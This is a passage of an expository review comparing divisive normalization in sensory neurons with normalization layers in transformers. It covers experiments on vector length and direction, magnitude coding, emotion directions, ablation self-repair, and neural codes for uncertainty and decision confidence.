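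The behavioural effect is therefore uncertain, and it is a poor test of whether parietal neurons normalize. They could normalize without producing the effect if the brain makes the choice elsewhere, or if the noise shrinks along with the responses. The parietal recordings also do not show that the brain stores values in normalized form, and there is little evidence that it does.

### What to look for in other networks that normalize

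The same possibilities are worth checking in any network that divides out overall activity, including a transformer.

The division may be incomplete, as it is in visual cortex. In a transformer, the constant $\epsilon$ is too small to have this effect, but a reference component can have it instead. This possibility follows from the formula alone, so finding it in a model would confirm the algebra more than the analogy with brains.

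Some units may carry intensity separately, as L3 and the M1 cells do. A transformer cannot route a signal around normalization in quite this way, because each layer normalizes whatever it reads from the residual stream. But a feedforward layer can compute a feature's strength and write it along a separate direction. RMSNorm then divides this signal along with the rest of the vector, so the signal's size is meaningful only relative to the other components.

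A model could avoid that problem by using several directions with different thresholds, like M1 cells with different sensitivities. One direction might be active for any displeasure and another only for fury. Rescaling the vector can't change which directions are active, just as a list of active piriform neurons doesn't depend on how strongly each one fires. The experiments on flies suggest that if two directions carry the same intensity, removing only one may have no visible effect, so researchers should also remove both together.

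Intensity might also affect the order of processing. A transformer has no spikes and computes all the components of a layer's output in one step, so the nearest equivalent to a delay is depth. A strong feature might appear in the residual stream several layers before a weak one. However, the stream is a running sum, with no record of which layer added what. Later layers could recover the order only if different layers wrote in different directions, which would turn the timing code into a direction code. Appearing early could still have an effect without such a code, because more layers could act on the feature.

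Finally, some absolute quantities should be missing. In attention, scores of 12 and 11 give two tokens the same weights as scores of 2 and 1. The weights show which token matches the query better, but not whether either matches it well. A parietal neuron's response has a similar ambiguity, but the semi-saturation constant preserves some information about the total in the population's response. Softmax has no such constant, so its weights always add up to one.

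## Do language models encode intensity in length or in direction?

The formula for normalization implies that a transformer layer can't use the length of a token's vector. It doesn't settle whether an experimenter could get information from the length, or whether changing the length would harm the model. Several experiments have tested this by measuring length and direction separately, or by changing one while holding the other fixed.

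### Probes on length alone

Aparin and Gaintseva trained their three kinds of probe on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether an answer was truthful, whether a film review was positive (using one dataset of short sentences and one of full reviews) and whether an online comment was toxic.

Normalizing the vectors to remove their length changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, probes classified short review sentences with 92.0% accuracy from raw vectors, 92.5% from normalized vectors and 45.2% from lengths alone.

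Length was just as uninformative in Gemma as in the other models, even though it varied far more in Gemma, where its standard deviation was about half its mean. A lack of variation in length therefore does not explain why it was uninformative.

However, every task had only two categories, so the results do not establish how models encode degrees. If length encoded intensity, furious and glowing reviews would both have long vectors and lukewarm ones would have short vectors, so length would not help a probe separate positive from negative. Toxicity is a fairer test because toxic comments are presumably more intense than harmless ones, but length alone scored only 47% to 57% there too.

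### Steering with a longer vector

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether length matters when a researcher steers a model. They turned each token's vector toward a concept direction until the cosine of the angle between them reached a chosen value $\gamma$. They then multiplied the vector's length by a factor $\beta$:

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Here $r$ is the original length, $s$ is the concept direction and $v$ is the direction of the rest of the vector. The intervention took place at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

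The table compares the original length ($\beta = 1$) with a 20% increase ($\beta = 1.2$). Perplexity is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The concept effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often the output was truthful, positive or non-toxic.

| Cosine $\gamma$ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Concept effect, original length | Concept effect, 20% longer |
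|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At the strongest setting, the extra length lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and barely changed the concept effect. But perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, so the model was badly broken. At a cosine of 0.3, which gave most of the available concept effect, the extra length made almost no difference.

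Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept. This seems inconsistent with normalization. At a cosine of 0.7, the component unrelated to the concept is 71% as long as the whole vector for any value of $\beta$, so the next layer receives the same proportions. Another possible explanation is that a longer residual vector turns less when later layers add their updates, and updates computed from a distorted vector may do more harm than good.

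The benefit may also depend on the steering method. When the researchers added the same vector to every token, restoring the original length hardly changed the results. When they instead adjusted the added vector for each token so that all tokens reached the same cosine, restoring the length did much more damage at high strengths.

### Equal changes to length and direction

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared length with direction by moving each vector the same distance in two ways. They either lengthened or shortened the vector at random without changing its direction, or rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. For a vector of length 20, a move of 5 units means either a 25% change in length or a rotation of about 14 degrees.

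Their main model was Pythia-410M, a small open model that uses LayerNorm. They changed every token's vector at each of layers 8 to 15, out of 24, then measured the model's loss on 281 sentences. They also tested whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 200 pairs, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". With the vectors unchanged, the loss was 4.1 and accuracy on the pairs was 89.5%.

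| Distance moved | Added loss, length | Added loss, direction | Accuracy drop, length | Accuracy drop, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |

At the smallest distance, changing direction added 42.9 times as much loss as changing length. For subject-verb agreement, changing length had the larger effect. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles, with direction mainly guiding attention and length supporting grammar.

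The loss result is expected given normalization, but the grammar result is puzzling. At a distance of 5, rotation raised perplexity from about 61 to roughly 2,600, making the model almost useless at predicting text, yet the model still chose the right verb 88% of the time. Rotation may have damaged predictions for both sentences of a pair about equally, leaving their ranking intact. Random changes in length might affect the two sentences unequally, because one could receive longer vectors and the other shorter ones. Accuracy would then fall even if length had no special connection to grammar.

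The direct evidence for such a connection is weak. The length of a token's vector had a correlation of 0.14 with the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, explaining 2% of the variance. A probe for parts of speech scored 82% from direction and 30% from length, with chance at 17%.

The results also vary between models. In OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, changing direction again raised the loss far more than changing length did. But restoring the original attention outputs repaired more of the damage from changing length than from changing direction, the opposite of the result in Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, changing length raised the loss about five times as much as changing direction did.

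The type of normalization probably doesn't explain TinyLlama's reversal, since LayerNorm and RMSNorm both remove length. The models Aparin and Gaintseva steered all use RMSNorm, and when the steering was weak, making the vector 10% shorter or 20% longer at one layer barely affected perplexity. The length of TinyLlama's vectors may matter more, because a move of 2 units is small for a vector of length 20 but would nearly erase one of length 2.1.

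### How a change that the next layer cannot read does harm

When an experimenter changes a vector's length, the next layer still adds its usual update, but the update turns the vector by a different angle. The effect should therefore first appear one layer later.

Vardhan and Teja's measurements show this delay. They used entropy to measure how widely each layer spread its attention over the tokens. The changes began at layer 8. In layer 9, rotation raised the entropy by 0.025, while changing the length left it the same to three decimal places. Changing the length did affect the entropy in layer 10, where it changed it by 0.025.

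Another of their experiments fits this account. They changed the lengths as before but gave layers 8 to 15 the normalized inputs from an undisturbed run, so those layers wrote their usual updates. This removed only 30% of the added loss. The rest must have reached the later layers through the residual stream, where the usual updates were added to vectors of the wrong length. Each change in length rescaled everything earlier layers had written but not what later layers would add. Length can therefore matter a great deal in a pre-norm model without encoding anything about the text, because it sets how much earlier layers' contributions weigh against later ones.

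### Number, duration and distance

Numbers are convenient for testing how models encode degree because their sizes are known. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) recorded the residual stream of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as they processed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each in five short sentences. Cacioli then compared the distances between the numbers' vectors with distances on a linear scale, where 1 and 2 are as far apart as 999 and 1,000, and on a logarithmic scale, where 1 and 2 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000.

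The logarithmic scale fitted better in all 16 layers in the second half of each model. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale. The logarithmic scale also fitted better for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

This measure still works after normalization. Cacioli calculated the distances twice, once the ordinary way and once from the angles between vectors, which do not depend on length. Both calculations favoured the logarithmic scale in every case. But the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressed scales, and a reference component also produces a compressed curve.

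Efficient coding may explain the compression. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in web text, so a system with limited precision should separate small numbers more finely. Cacioli confirmed the imbalance in six million numbers from web pages, but did not train models on text with a different balance, so the link between the imbalance and the compression is only a correlation.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found that models represent the size of numbers on a compressed scale, which it compares to the human mental number line. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the raw vectors. Raw vectors include length, so success with such a probe doesn't by itself show that the information survives normalization.

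A model may not use the scale that Cacioli measured. Llama was more accurate at choosing the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", when the ratio between them was greater. Shifting its vectors along the number-size direction in layer 5 affected its answers about four times as much as shifting them in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift had little more effect than a random one. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. Their scales seem to be tied to particular units, because vectors for the same duration in different units were less alike than vectors for different durations in the same unit.

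Number size is also an imperfect stand-in for intensity. A text about 700 chairs is not more intense than one about 7 chairs. And because almost all the numbers were single tokens in Llama, the model could learn a separate vector for each.

### Dose and strength of emotion

A dose of medicine comes closer, because a larger number makes the situation more alarming. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions.

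They then gave the model messages that differed only in how much Tylenol the user claimed to have taken. Activity along the "terrified" direction was higher for 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than for 1,000 mg. The difference appeared mainly in late layers, after the model had combined the number with its context, and was largest just before the reply. Anthropic reports in its summary that activity along the "afraid" direction rose steadily with the dose while activity along "calm" fell.

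It is less certain that this measure holds up after normalization. If activity means the projection of the vector onto the emotion's direction, it grows with the vector's length as well as with the emotion's share of the vector. Cosines would rule out an effect of length. Sofroniew and colleagues used cosines for twelve scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching directions stood out, but those scenarios vary the kind of emotion, not its intensity.

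The emotion directions also vary with intensity. One of the main axes along which they differ runs from quiet emotions, such as nostalgia, to strong ones, such as outrage and enthusiasm. For 45 of the emotions, position on this axis correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. Outrage and enthusiasm are opposites in pleasantness but lie on the same side of the axis, so the model has a direction for emotional intensity that is partly separate from the kind of emotion. Similarly, the fly's L3 neurons signal brightness separately from contrast. Normalization would preserve differences in intensity along this axis because they are differences in direction. However, the axis compares different emotions, so it does not show how the model distinguishes mild from extreme outrage.

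The model uses the emotion directions when it makes choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the tokens that described an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They added each direction at only one strength, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model responds differently to different strengths of a direction.

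*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides texts for a more direct test, which convey emotions without emotional keywords. In earlier work with a smaller set, probes on six models perfectly detected whether a text was emotional. The larger set is meant for testing whether the models' activity scales with an emotion's intensity. A researcher could use it to train one probe for intensity on length and another on direction, as Aparin and Gaintseva did for categories.

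### Is there a reference component?

For normalization to preserve a feature's size, the rest of the vector must have a fairly steady length. The mean vector, which all tokens share, could be one steady part. If every vector has length one, the average cosine between pairs of vectors equals the squared length of their mean, so an average cosine of 0.25 would mean that the shared part is half as long as a whole vector. Vardhan and Teja note that Kawin Ethayarajh found in 2019 that language models' vectors are spread very unevenly across directions. A large shared mean could produce this unevenness, but so could a few highly variable directions.

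The total length matters more directly because normalization divides by it. Aparin and Gaintseva measured it at the last token of each prompt, three quarters of the way through the model. In the Llama and Qwen models, its standard deviation within a typical collection of texts was only 6% to 9% of its mean, so normalization divides these tokens by nearly the same number. If displeasure doubles, its normalized coordinate also nearly doubles, with an error of perhaps 10%. Many small, varying features can add up to a steady total, so no single component has to act as the reference.

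Lengths were less steady in Gemma, where the standard deviation was 53% of the mean. They also vary greatly when all the tokens of a prompt are pooled, mainly because the first token has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen.

The outlier coordinates, a few dimensions with very large values, are another candidate for the reference. In the models that Qiu and colleagues examined, they contribute much to the divisor and little to the next layer's input, as a reference should. But *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that such coordinates have unusually high variance as well as high means, and its data suggest that some of this variation depends on the text.

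They compared the vectors of 78 English words, such as "walk", when used as nouns and as verbs. They first subtracted the overall mean, which removes anything constant, and rescaled each dimension to stop the outliers from dominating. In Pythia-1.4B, the noun–verb difference accounted for 8.6% of the variation they analysed with the rescaling and 12.4% without it. If the outliers had been constant, subtracting the mean would already have removed them. In three models trained on much less text, the rescaling made little difference.

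A stronger test would change only the suspected reference. If later layers measure intensity relative to it, halving it should increase the measured intensity of every other feature, and the model should treat "disappointing" more like "vile".

### Does a strong feature suppress the others?

In visual cortex, a bold grating can almost erase the response to a faint one. Normalization in a transformer also weakens other features when one grows, but how much depends on the strong feature's share of the vector. If the strong feature is at right angles to the others and its cosine with the whole vector is $\gamma$, the others shrink to $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ of the size they would have without it. They lose 0.5% at a cosine of 0.1, 13% at 0.5, and 29% at 0.7. Strong suppression through the divisor therefore requires a feature that dominates the vector, and a typical feature among thousands probably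 doesn't.

Steering can create such a feature. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, strong steering that preserved the original length greatly raised perplexity and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They suggest the added concept crowds out other information, but it also affects the output directly. Pushing a model hard toward positive language would make it worse at predicting an encyclopedia article even if its other features kept their full size.

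A cleaner test would add a vector that later layers barely use, perhaps along an outlier coordinate with a tiny gain. The vector would increase the divisor without contributing content, like a grating that suppresses a neuron without driving it. Any loss of ability would then be better evidence of suppression.

### Self-repair after ablation

Removing part of the vector can also strengthen what remains, which complicates ablation experiments. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then measured the logit of the correct next token. It often fell by less than the head had contributed, because other parts of the model made up some of the difference.

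The final normalization can do this by itself. Let $S$ be its divisor before the ablation and $S'$ its divisor afterwards. If $c$ is the change in the head's direct contribution and nothing else in the model responds, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,c$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5. If the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

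Removing or replacing a useful head's output usually shrinks the divisor, probably because that output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The divisor shrank for 91% of those tokens when they substituted output from unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

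Rushing and Nanda suggest in their introduction that normalization may account for 30% of self-repair, but in their detailed analysis the 30% is a share of the head's direct effect. The size of normalization's contribution to self-repair is therefore uncertain. Some of the remaining self-repair comes from small sets of neurons in the feedforward layers. The same calculation applies to RMSNorm.

This kind of repair does little to restore the prediction, because the smaller divisor scales up every logit by the same factor. Suppose a rival token in the example has a logit of 14, to which the head contributes nothing. The correct token leads by 1 before the ablation. Afterwards, its logit is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$ and the rival's is $14 \times 1.02 = 14.28$, so the lead is 0.51, compared with 0.50 without the change in scale. An experimenter who measures only the correct token's logit would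 conclude that the model had repaired more than half the damage, even though the lead has hardly recovered.

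## How can a normalizing brain represent confidence?

People and other animals often allow for how reliable their senses are. Someone searching for a ringing phone relies mostly on sight in a bright room and more on sound in a dark one. To do this, the brain needs to know each sense's estimate and how uncertain that estimate is. One family of theories holds that neurons signal certainty by how much they fire, and another that they signal it by how variable their firing is, both of which normalization affects.

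### More spikes, more certainty

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed that the overall activity of a population of neurons encodes certainty. Their theory, known as probabilistic population codes, treats the variability of neurons as part of how the brain encodes probabilities rather than as a nuisance (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018, *The Redemption of Noise*).

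The simplest version assumes Poisson noise, which means that over repeated presentations of a stimulus, the variance of a neuron's spike count equals its mean. Suppose neuron *i* prefers orientation $\theta_i$ and fires $g f_i(\theta)$ spikes on average, where $g$ is a gain that all the neurons share and $f_i$ is a bell curve of width $w$. If the neurons fire independently and their preferences cover all orientations evenly, the probability of observing spike counts $r_i$ depends on the orientation as follows:

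$$\log P(r\mid\theta) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(\theta) + \text{const} = -\sum_i r_i\,\frac{(\theta-\theta_i)^2}{2w^2} + \text{const}$$

If all orientations were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities given the spikes form a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\theta_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{w^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The best estimate is the average of the neurons' preferred orientations, weighted by their spike counts. Its variance depends only on the total number of spikes, so halving the gain doubles the variance on average. With a tuning width of 20 degrees, 100 spikes give a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 50 spikes give 2.8 degrees.

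This code makes it easy to combine cues by adding their spikes neuron by neuron. If one population fires 80 spikes centred on 10 degrees and another fires 20 centred on 20 degrees, the sum is 100 spikes centred on 12 degrees, so the more reliable cue automatically counts four times as much.

### What division does to this code

Normalization can make such a code overconfident. Suppose an early population fires 100 spikes for a bold grating and 25 for a faint one, giving estimates with standard deviations of 2 and 4 degrees. A later population then divides its input so that it always fires 100 spikes. Division can't restore lost information, so estimates from the faint grating are still off by about 4 degrees, but the formula now gives 2 degrees for both gratings.

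Division in V1 is incomplete, so some of the signal remains. The matched neuron's responses in the earlier worked example imply a variance that would fall almost fivefold as contrast rises from 5% to 40%, but only by about 4% from 40% to 80%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on where the noise arises. If it arises mostly in the V1 neurons' spiking, after the division, total activity remains a good measure of certainty, because a population that fires only slightly more at 80% contrast also carries only slightly more information. But total activity may not reflect uncertainty that was already present in the input, such as when the image was ambiguous.

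Early work on normalization and probability focused more on estimating the stimulus than on how certain the estimate was. In *Divisive Normalization, Line Attractor Networks and Ideal Observers*, Denève, Pouget and Latham (1998) found in simulations that division comes close to extracting the most probable stimulus from a noisy population of neurons.

### Division as a step in a probability calculation

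Division can also help to calculate certainty correctly. In *Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization*, Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011) studied marginalization, which means finding the probability of one quantity by summing over all possible values of another that affects the evidence but is not of interest.

For example, to reach for an object, an animal needs to know where the object is relative to its head. It can add the object's position on the retina to the direction in which its eyes point. Both are uncertain, and once the animal has allowed for eye direction, it no longer needs it. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, their variances add. In a probabilistic population code with equal tuning widths, each variance is $w^2$ divided by a spike count $N$, so

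$$\frac{w^2}{N_{\text{head}}} = \frac{w^2}{N_{\text{retina}}} + \frac{w^2}{N_{\text{eye}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{head}} = \frac{N_{\text{retina}}\,N_{\text{eye}}}{N_{\text{retina}} + N_{\text{eye}}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two activities and the divisor adds them, so inputs of 100 and 100 spikes should produce 50 spikes, and inputs of 100 and 25 should produce 20. If $N_{\text{eye}}$ is fixed, the output levels off as $N_{\text{retina}}$ grows, much as a V1 neuron's response levels off with contrast. The ceiling is $N_{\text{eye}}$, because the animal can't be more certain of the object's position relative to its head than it is of where its eyes point.

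In this calculation, division sets total activity to the level that correctly represents the remaining uncertainty, rather than holding it constant. Beck and colleagues showed that networks combining a quadratic step with divisive normalization can perform several common marginalizations nearly optimally. They list visual tracking, odour recognition and motor control among the tasks that need marginalization. Their result requires spike counts whose variance is proportional to their mean, and tuning curves that keep their shape when the gain changes. The cat recordings by Busse and colleagues fit the second condition well, since contrast changed the height of the hump of activity but not its width.

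The unwanted quantity can also be contrast, as in the scale mixture model of natural images. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* describes the division in this model as "explaining away" the contrast.

But a circuit doesn't need explicit division for any of this. *Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks* reports that a network with one layer of randomly connected units and trained output weights can perform essentially the same computation. So evidence that a brain area marginalizes would not show that it uses division.

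### Noise in the divisor

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, proposed that the average response encodes the stimulus while variability in the gain encodes uncertainty. They start from the observation that spike counts in visual cortex vary more than Poisson noise allows. To describe the excess, they multiply the neuron's average response by a gain that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$, and which changes from trial to trial. If the mean spike count is $\lambda$, its variance is

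$$\text{variance} = \lambda + \sigma_G^2\lambda^2$$

For a neuron that averages 20 spikes, the variance is 24 if $\sigma_G$ is 0.10 and 45 if it is 0.25.

Normalization can explain why $\sigma_G$ depends on the stimulus. The divisor sums the activity of many neurons, and neurons are noisy, so Hénaff and colleagues added random noise $\varepsilon$ to it:

$$R = \left(\frac{D}{\beta + \text{pool} + \varepsilon}\right)^p$$

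Here $D$ is the neuron's drive and $\beta$ plays the part of the semi-saturation constant. If the noise is small, it changes the response by a fraction of about $-p\,\varepsilon/(\beta+\text{pool})$. When $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_N$, the gain therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_G = \frac{\sigma_N\,p}{\beta + \text{pool}}$$

The noise in the divisor is the same for every stimulus, but it changes the gain more when the divisor is small. With the fitted values of $p = 2$ and $\sigma_N = 0.35$, the gain variability is 0.10 for a divisor of 7 and 0.20 for a divisor of 3.5. A faint grating hardly activates the pool, so it makes the gain more variable without any part of the circuit having to calculate the uncertainty.

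### Gain variability in V1 and V2

To test the idea, the researchers reanalysed recordings from V1 and V2, the next visual area, in anaesthetized macaques. The monkeys had viewed mixtures of drifting gratings for a second at a time. Lowering a mixture's contrast from 100% to 33%, or spreading its gratings over a wider range of orientations, made its orientation uncertain. Five spreads and two contrasts gave ten conditions.

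The researchers measured uncertainty by calculating how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate orientation from a neuron's average responses, assuming Poisson noise. They left the measured variability out of this calculation so that it could not create a correlation by itself.

In an example neuron, lowering the contrast roughly halved the response, nearly tripled the uncertainty, and raised gain variability from 0.10 to 0.25. Spreading the gratings also raised uncertainty and gain variability. Averaged over all the neurons, uncertainty and gain variability had a correlation of 0.80 across the ten conditions. The median correlation for individual neurons was 0.49.

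Neurons whose gain became more variable at low contrast also tended to have more variable gain when the spread was wide (a correlation of 0.69). A single mechanism could therefore produce both effects, and the noisy divisor is a good candidate. When Hénaff and colleagues fitted the divisor's noise level to the high-contrast conditions only, the model predicted how much gain variability increased at low contrast. The model also explains the effect of spread, because a wide mixture activates a pool of narrowly tuned neurons less.

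The Fano factor, a simpler measure of variability that divides the variance of the spike count by its mean, had no systematic relationship with uncertainty. In the model it equals $1 + \sigma_G^2\lambda$, so it stays the same if gain variability $\sigma_G$ doubles while the mean response $\lambda$ falls to a quarter.

The recordings don't rule out that overall activity also signals uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is calculated from average responses, and it rises whenever those responses shrink, as they did at low contrast.

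A second set of recordings tested whether gain variability reflects uncertainty about the particular feature a neuron represents. V2 neurons are selective for visual texture, such as the pattern of rippling water, but V1 neurons are not. The monkeys saw synthetic textures and noise images with the same spectrum but no distinctive texture. In V2, gain variability was higher for the noise images, by a median of about 16%. In V1, the median difference was zero. The V2 effect is small, but its absence in V1 suggests that it doesn't come from a general difference between the two kinds of image.

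### Why a decoder must read many neurons at once

A neuron that always fires 20 spikes for a stimulus and one that fires anywhere from 10 to 30 can respond identically on a single trial, so a decoder needs several observations to detect variability. It could collect them from one neuron over time, if that neuron's gain changed quickly, or from many neurons at once.

Hénaff and colleagues tested how quickly the gain changes by counting the same spikes in windows from 62.5 milliseconds to one second. Fast changes would average out in longer windows, making the gain look steadier. A model with slow changes fitted better in 85.5% of the comparisons. Each neuron thus has roughly one gain value per trial, so an animal that has to act within a fraction of a second must compare gain across neurons.

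The researchers simulated 250 V1 neurons to see whether a decoder could do this. When they grouped trials by estimated gain variability, the rank correlation between that estimate and the error in estimated orientation was 0.99. But the decoder first estimated the stimulus's contrast and spread, then calculated the gain variability that the model predicts for them. So its success doesn't show that a brain area could measure the variability directly.

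They also described a direct method. Neurons in the same small column of cortex have similar preferences, so they should fire similar numbers of spikes, and any variation beyond Poisson noise must come from the gain. For one such group,

$$\sigma_G^2 \approx \frac{\text{variance across neurons} - \text{mean}}{\text{mean}^2}$$

If 50 neurons average 10 spikes with a variance of 16.25, the estimate of $\sigma_G$ is 0.25. In simulations, these estimates tracked the true value closely.

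The column method works only if the neurons' gains vary separately. If they all rise and fall together, the neurons in a column respond alike on every trial, and the formula gives zero however uncertain the stimulus is. This is a serious concern if the noise enters through a divisor, because neighbouring neurons are likely to share much of their pool. Weiss, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the diverse effects of divisive normalization on noise correlations*, fitted a model with noisy divisors to pairs of neurons in mouse V1 and found that the pairs often shared their normalization signals. The column method would miss any variation in gain that the neurons share. In simulations by Hénaff and colleagues, the decoder that used contrast and spread still tracked uncertainty when neurons shared two thirds of the variation in gain and it had less than 100 milliseconds of activity.

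The experiment also didn't measure behaviour, because the monkeys were anaesthetized. Hénaff and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Walker and colleagues, in which uncertainty decoded from V1 helped to explain animals' choices. But that study used a decoder that assumed no particular code, so it doesn't establish whether the animals relied on gain variability.

### Variability as sampling

*Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes that V1 responses vary because the brain is considering several possible interpretations of an image. In this sampling account, V1 activity represents one interpretation at any moment and another about 20 milliseconds later. Each interpretation appears in proportion to its probability, so a clear image produces similar activity from moment to moment and an ambiguous one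 produces varied activity.

Their model uses the shared multiplier from the scale mixture. In a version with one feature, the input is $x = v g + \text{noise}$, where $v$ is the contrast, $g$ is the pattern value that V1 has to infer, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Suppose that $g$ has a variance of 1 across natural images and that V1 already knows $v$. Standard probability theory then gives the distribution of possible values of $g$ for a given input:

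$$\text{mean} = \frac{v\,x}{\sigma^2+v^2} \approx g\,\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2+v^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v^2}$$

The mean follows Heeger's contrast curve with an exponent of 2, and the variance has the same divisor. With $\sigma$ at 10% contrast, the mean and variance change as follows.

| Contrast | Mean, as a share of $g$ | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
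| 5% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

*Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* reports the same connection in a fuller model, where the mean and variance of the inferred features both depend on division by the estimated multiplier. The sampling account therefore also includes normalization, but here the normalization follows from the inference and doesn't need a noisy divisor.

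At zero contrast, the image contains no information, so the samples come entirely from prior expectations, which would explain why neurons are active and highly variable in the dark. Orbán and colleagues set most of the model's parameters from natural images, and it reproduced several known features of V1, including the drop in variability when a stimulus appears and the lower variability at high contrast. Changing a grating's orientation, which hardly affects uncertainty, changes the average response much more than its relative variability. The recordings included awake macaques, so anaesthesia does not explain the effect of contrast. In the macaques, the Fano factor fell with contrast even after Orbán and colleagues matched the average responses, which removes the problem that made the Fano factor uninformative for Hénaff and colleagues.

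The noisy divisor and sampling accounts differ on timing. If V1 draws a new sample every 20 milliseconds, a single neuron's activity could reveal uncertainty within a few hundred milliseconds. The slow gain changes are evidence against this, although they are compatible with a version of sampling in which different neurons represent different samples at once. Gain changes may also be the wrong kind of variability to examine, because *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* proposes that Poisson spiking itself generates the samples, and Hénaff and colleagues treat that part of the variability as noise.

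Variability across trials is ambiguous evidence for sampling. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* points out that sensory noise and changing expectations can alter the inferred probabilities themselves from one trial to the next, so responses would then vary even if neurons encoded each set of probabilities without sampling. A brain might also combine the codes. In *Sampling based inference with linear probabilistic population codes*, Beck, Pouget and Latham (2010) generate samples within a population code and again find a role for divisive normalization.

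### Confidence at the moment of choice

Confidence in a decision is different from uncertainty about an orientation. Researchers have found signals of decision confidence in several brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes) and the lateral intraparietal area.

In a common test, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them move. Parietal neurons that favour the left target fire faster as evidence for leftward motion builds up, and the monkey looks left once their average activity reaches a certain level. That level is nearly the same for easy and hard decisions, so the neurons' average activity at the moment of choice is a poor measure of confidence. Full normalization similarly makes a population's total activity a poor measure of intensity, but the likely cause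 here is a decision threshold.

Many theories therefore derive confidence from the losing side's neurons, so that the animal should be surer the further those neurons are from the threshold. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) tested this with simultaneous recordings of 54 to 203 neurons from two monkeys. A linear decoder was trained to predict whether a choice was correct from the last tenth of a second of activity before the eye movement, using only the neurons that favoured one target. These neurons were more informative about whether the choice was correct when their target won than when it lost. Given a correct choice and an error, both for the target the neurons favoured, the decoder rated the correct choice higher 72% of the time.

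The information came from differences between the neurons. Some fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, while others fired more after slow decisions. Averaging across all the neurons cancelled these differences. The average activities of the two groups predicted accuracy as well as the activity of all the neurons taken individually.

The pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was also quite different from the one that predicted the choice. Treated as directions in the space of firing rates, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Activity along the choice direction distinguished left from right choices 96% of the time, but correct choices from errors only 57% of the time. So a population can represent confidence in the direction of its activity even when its average activity stays fixed.

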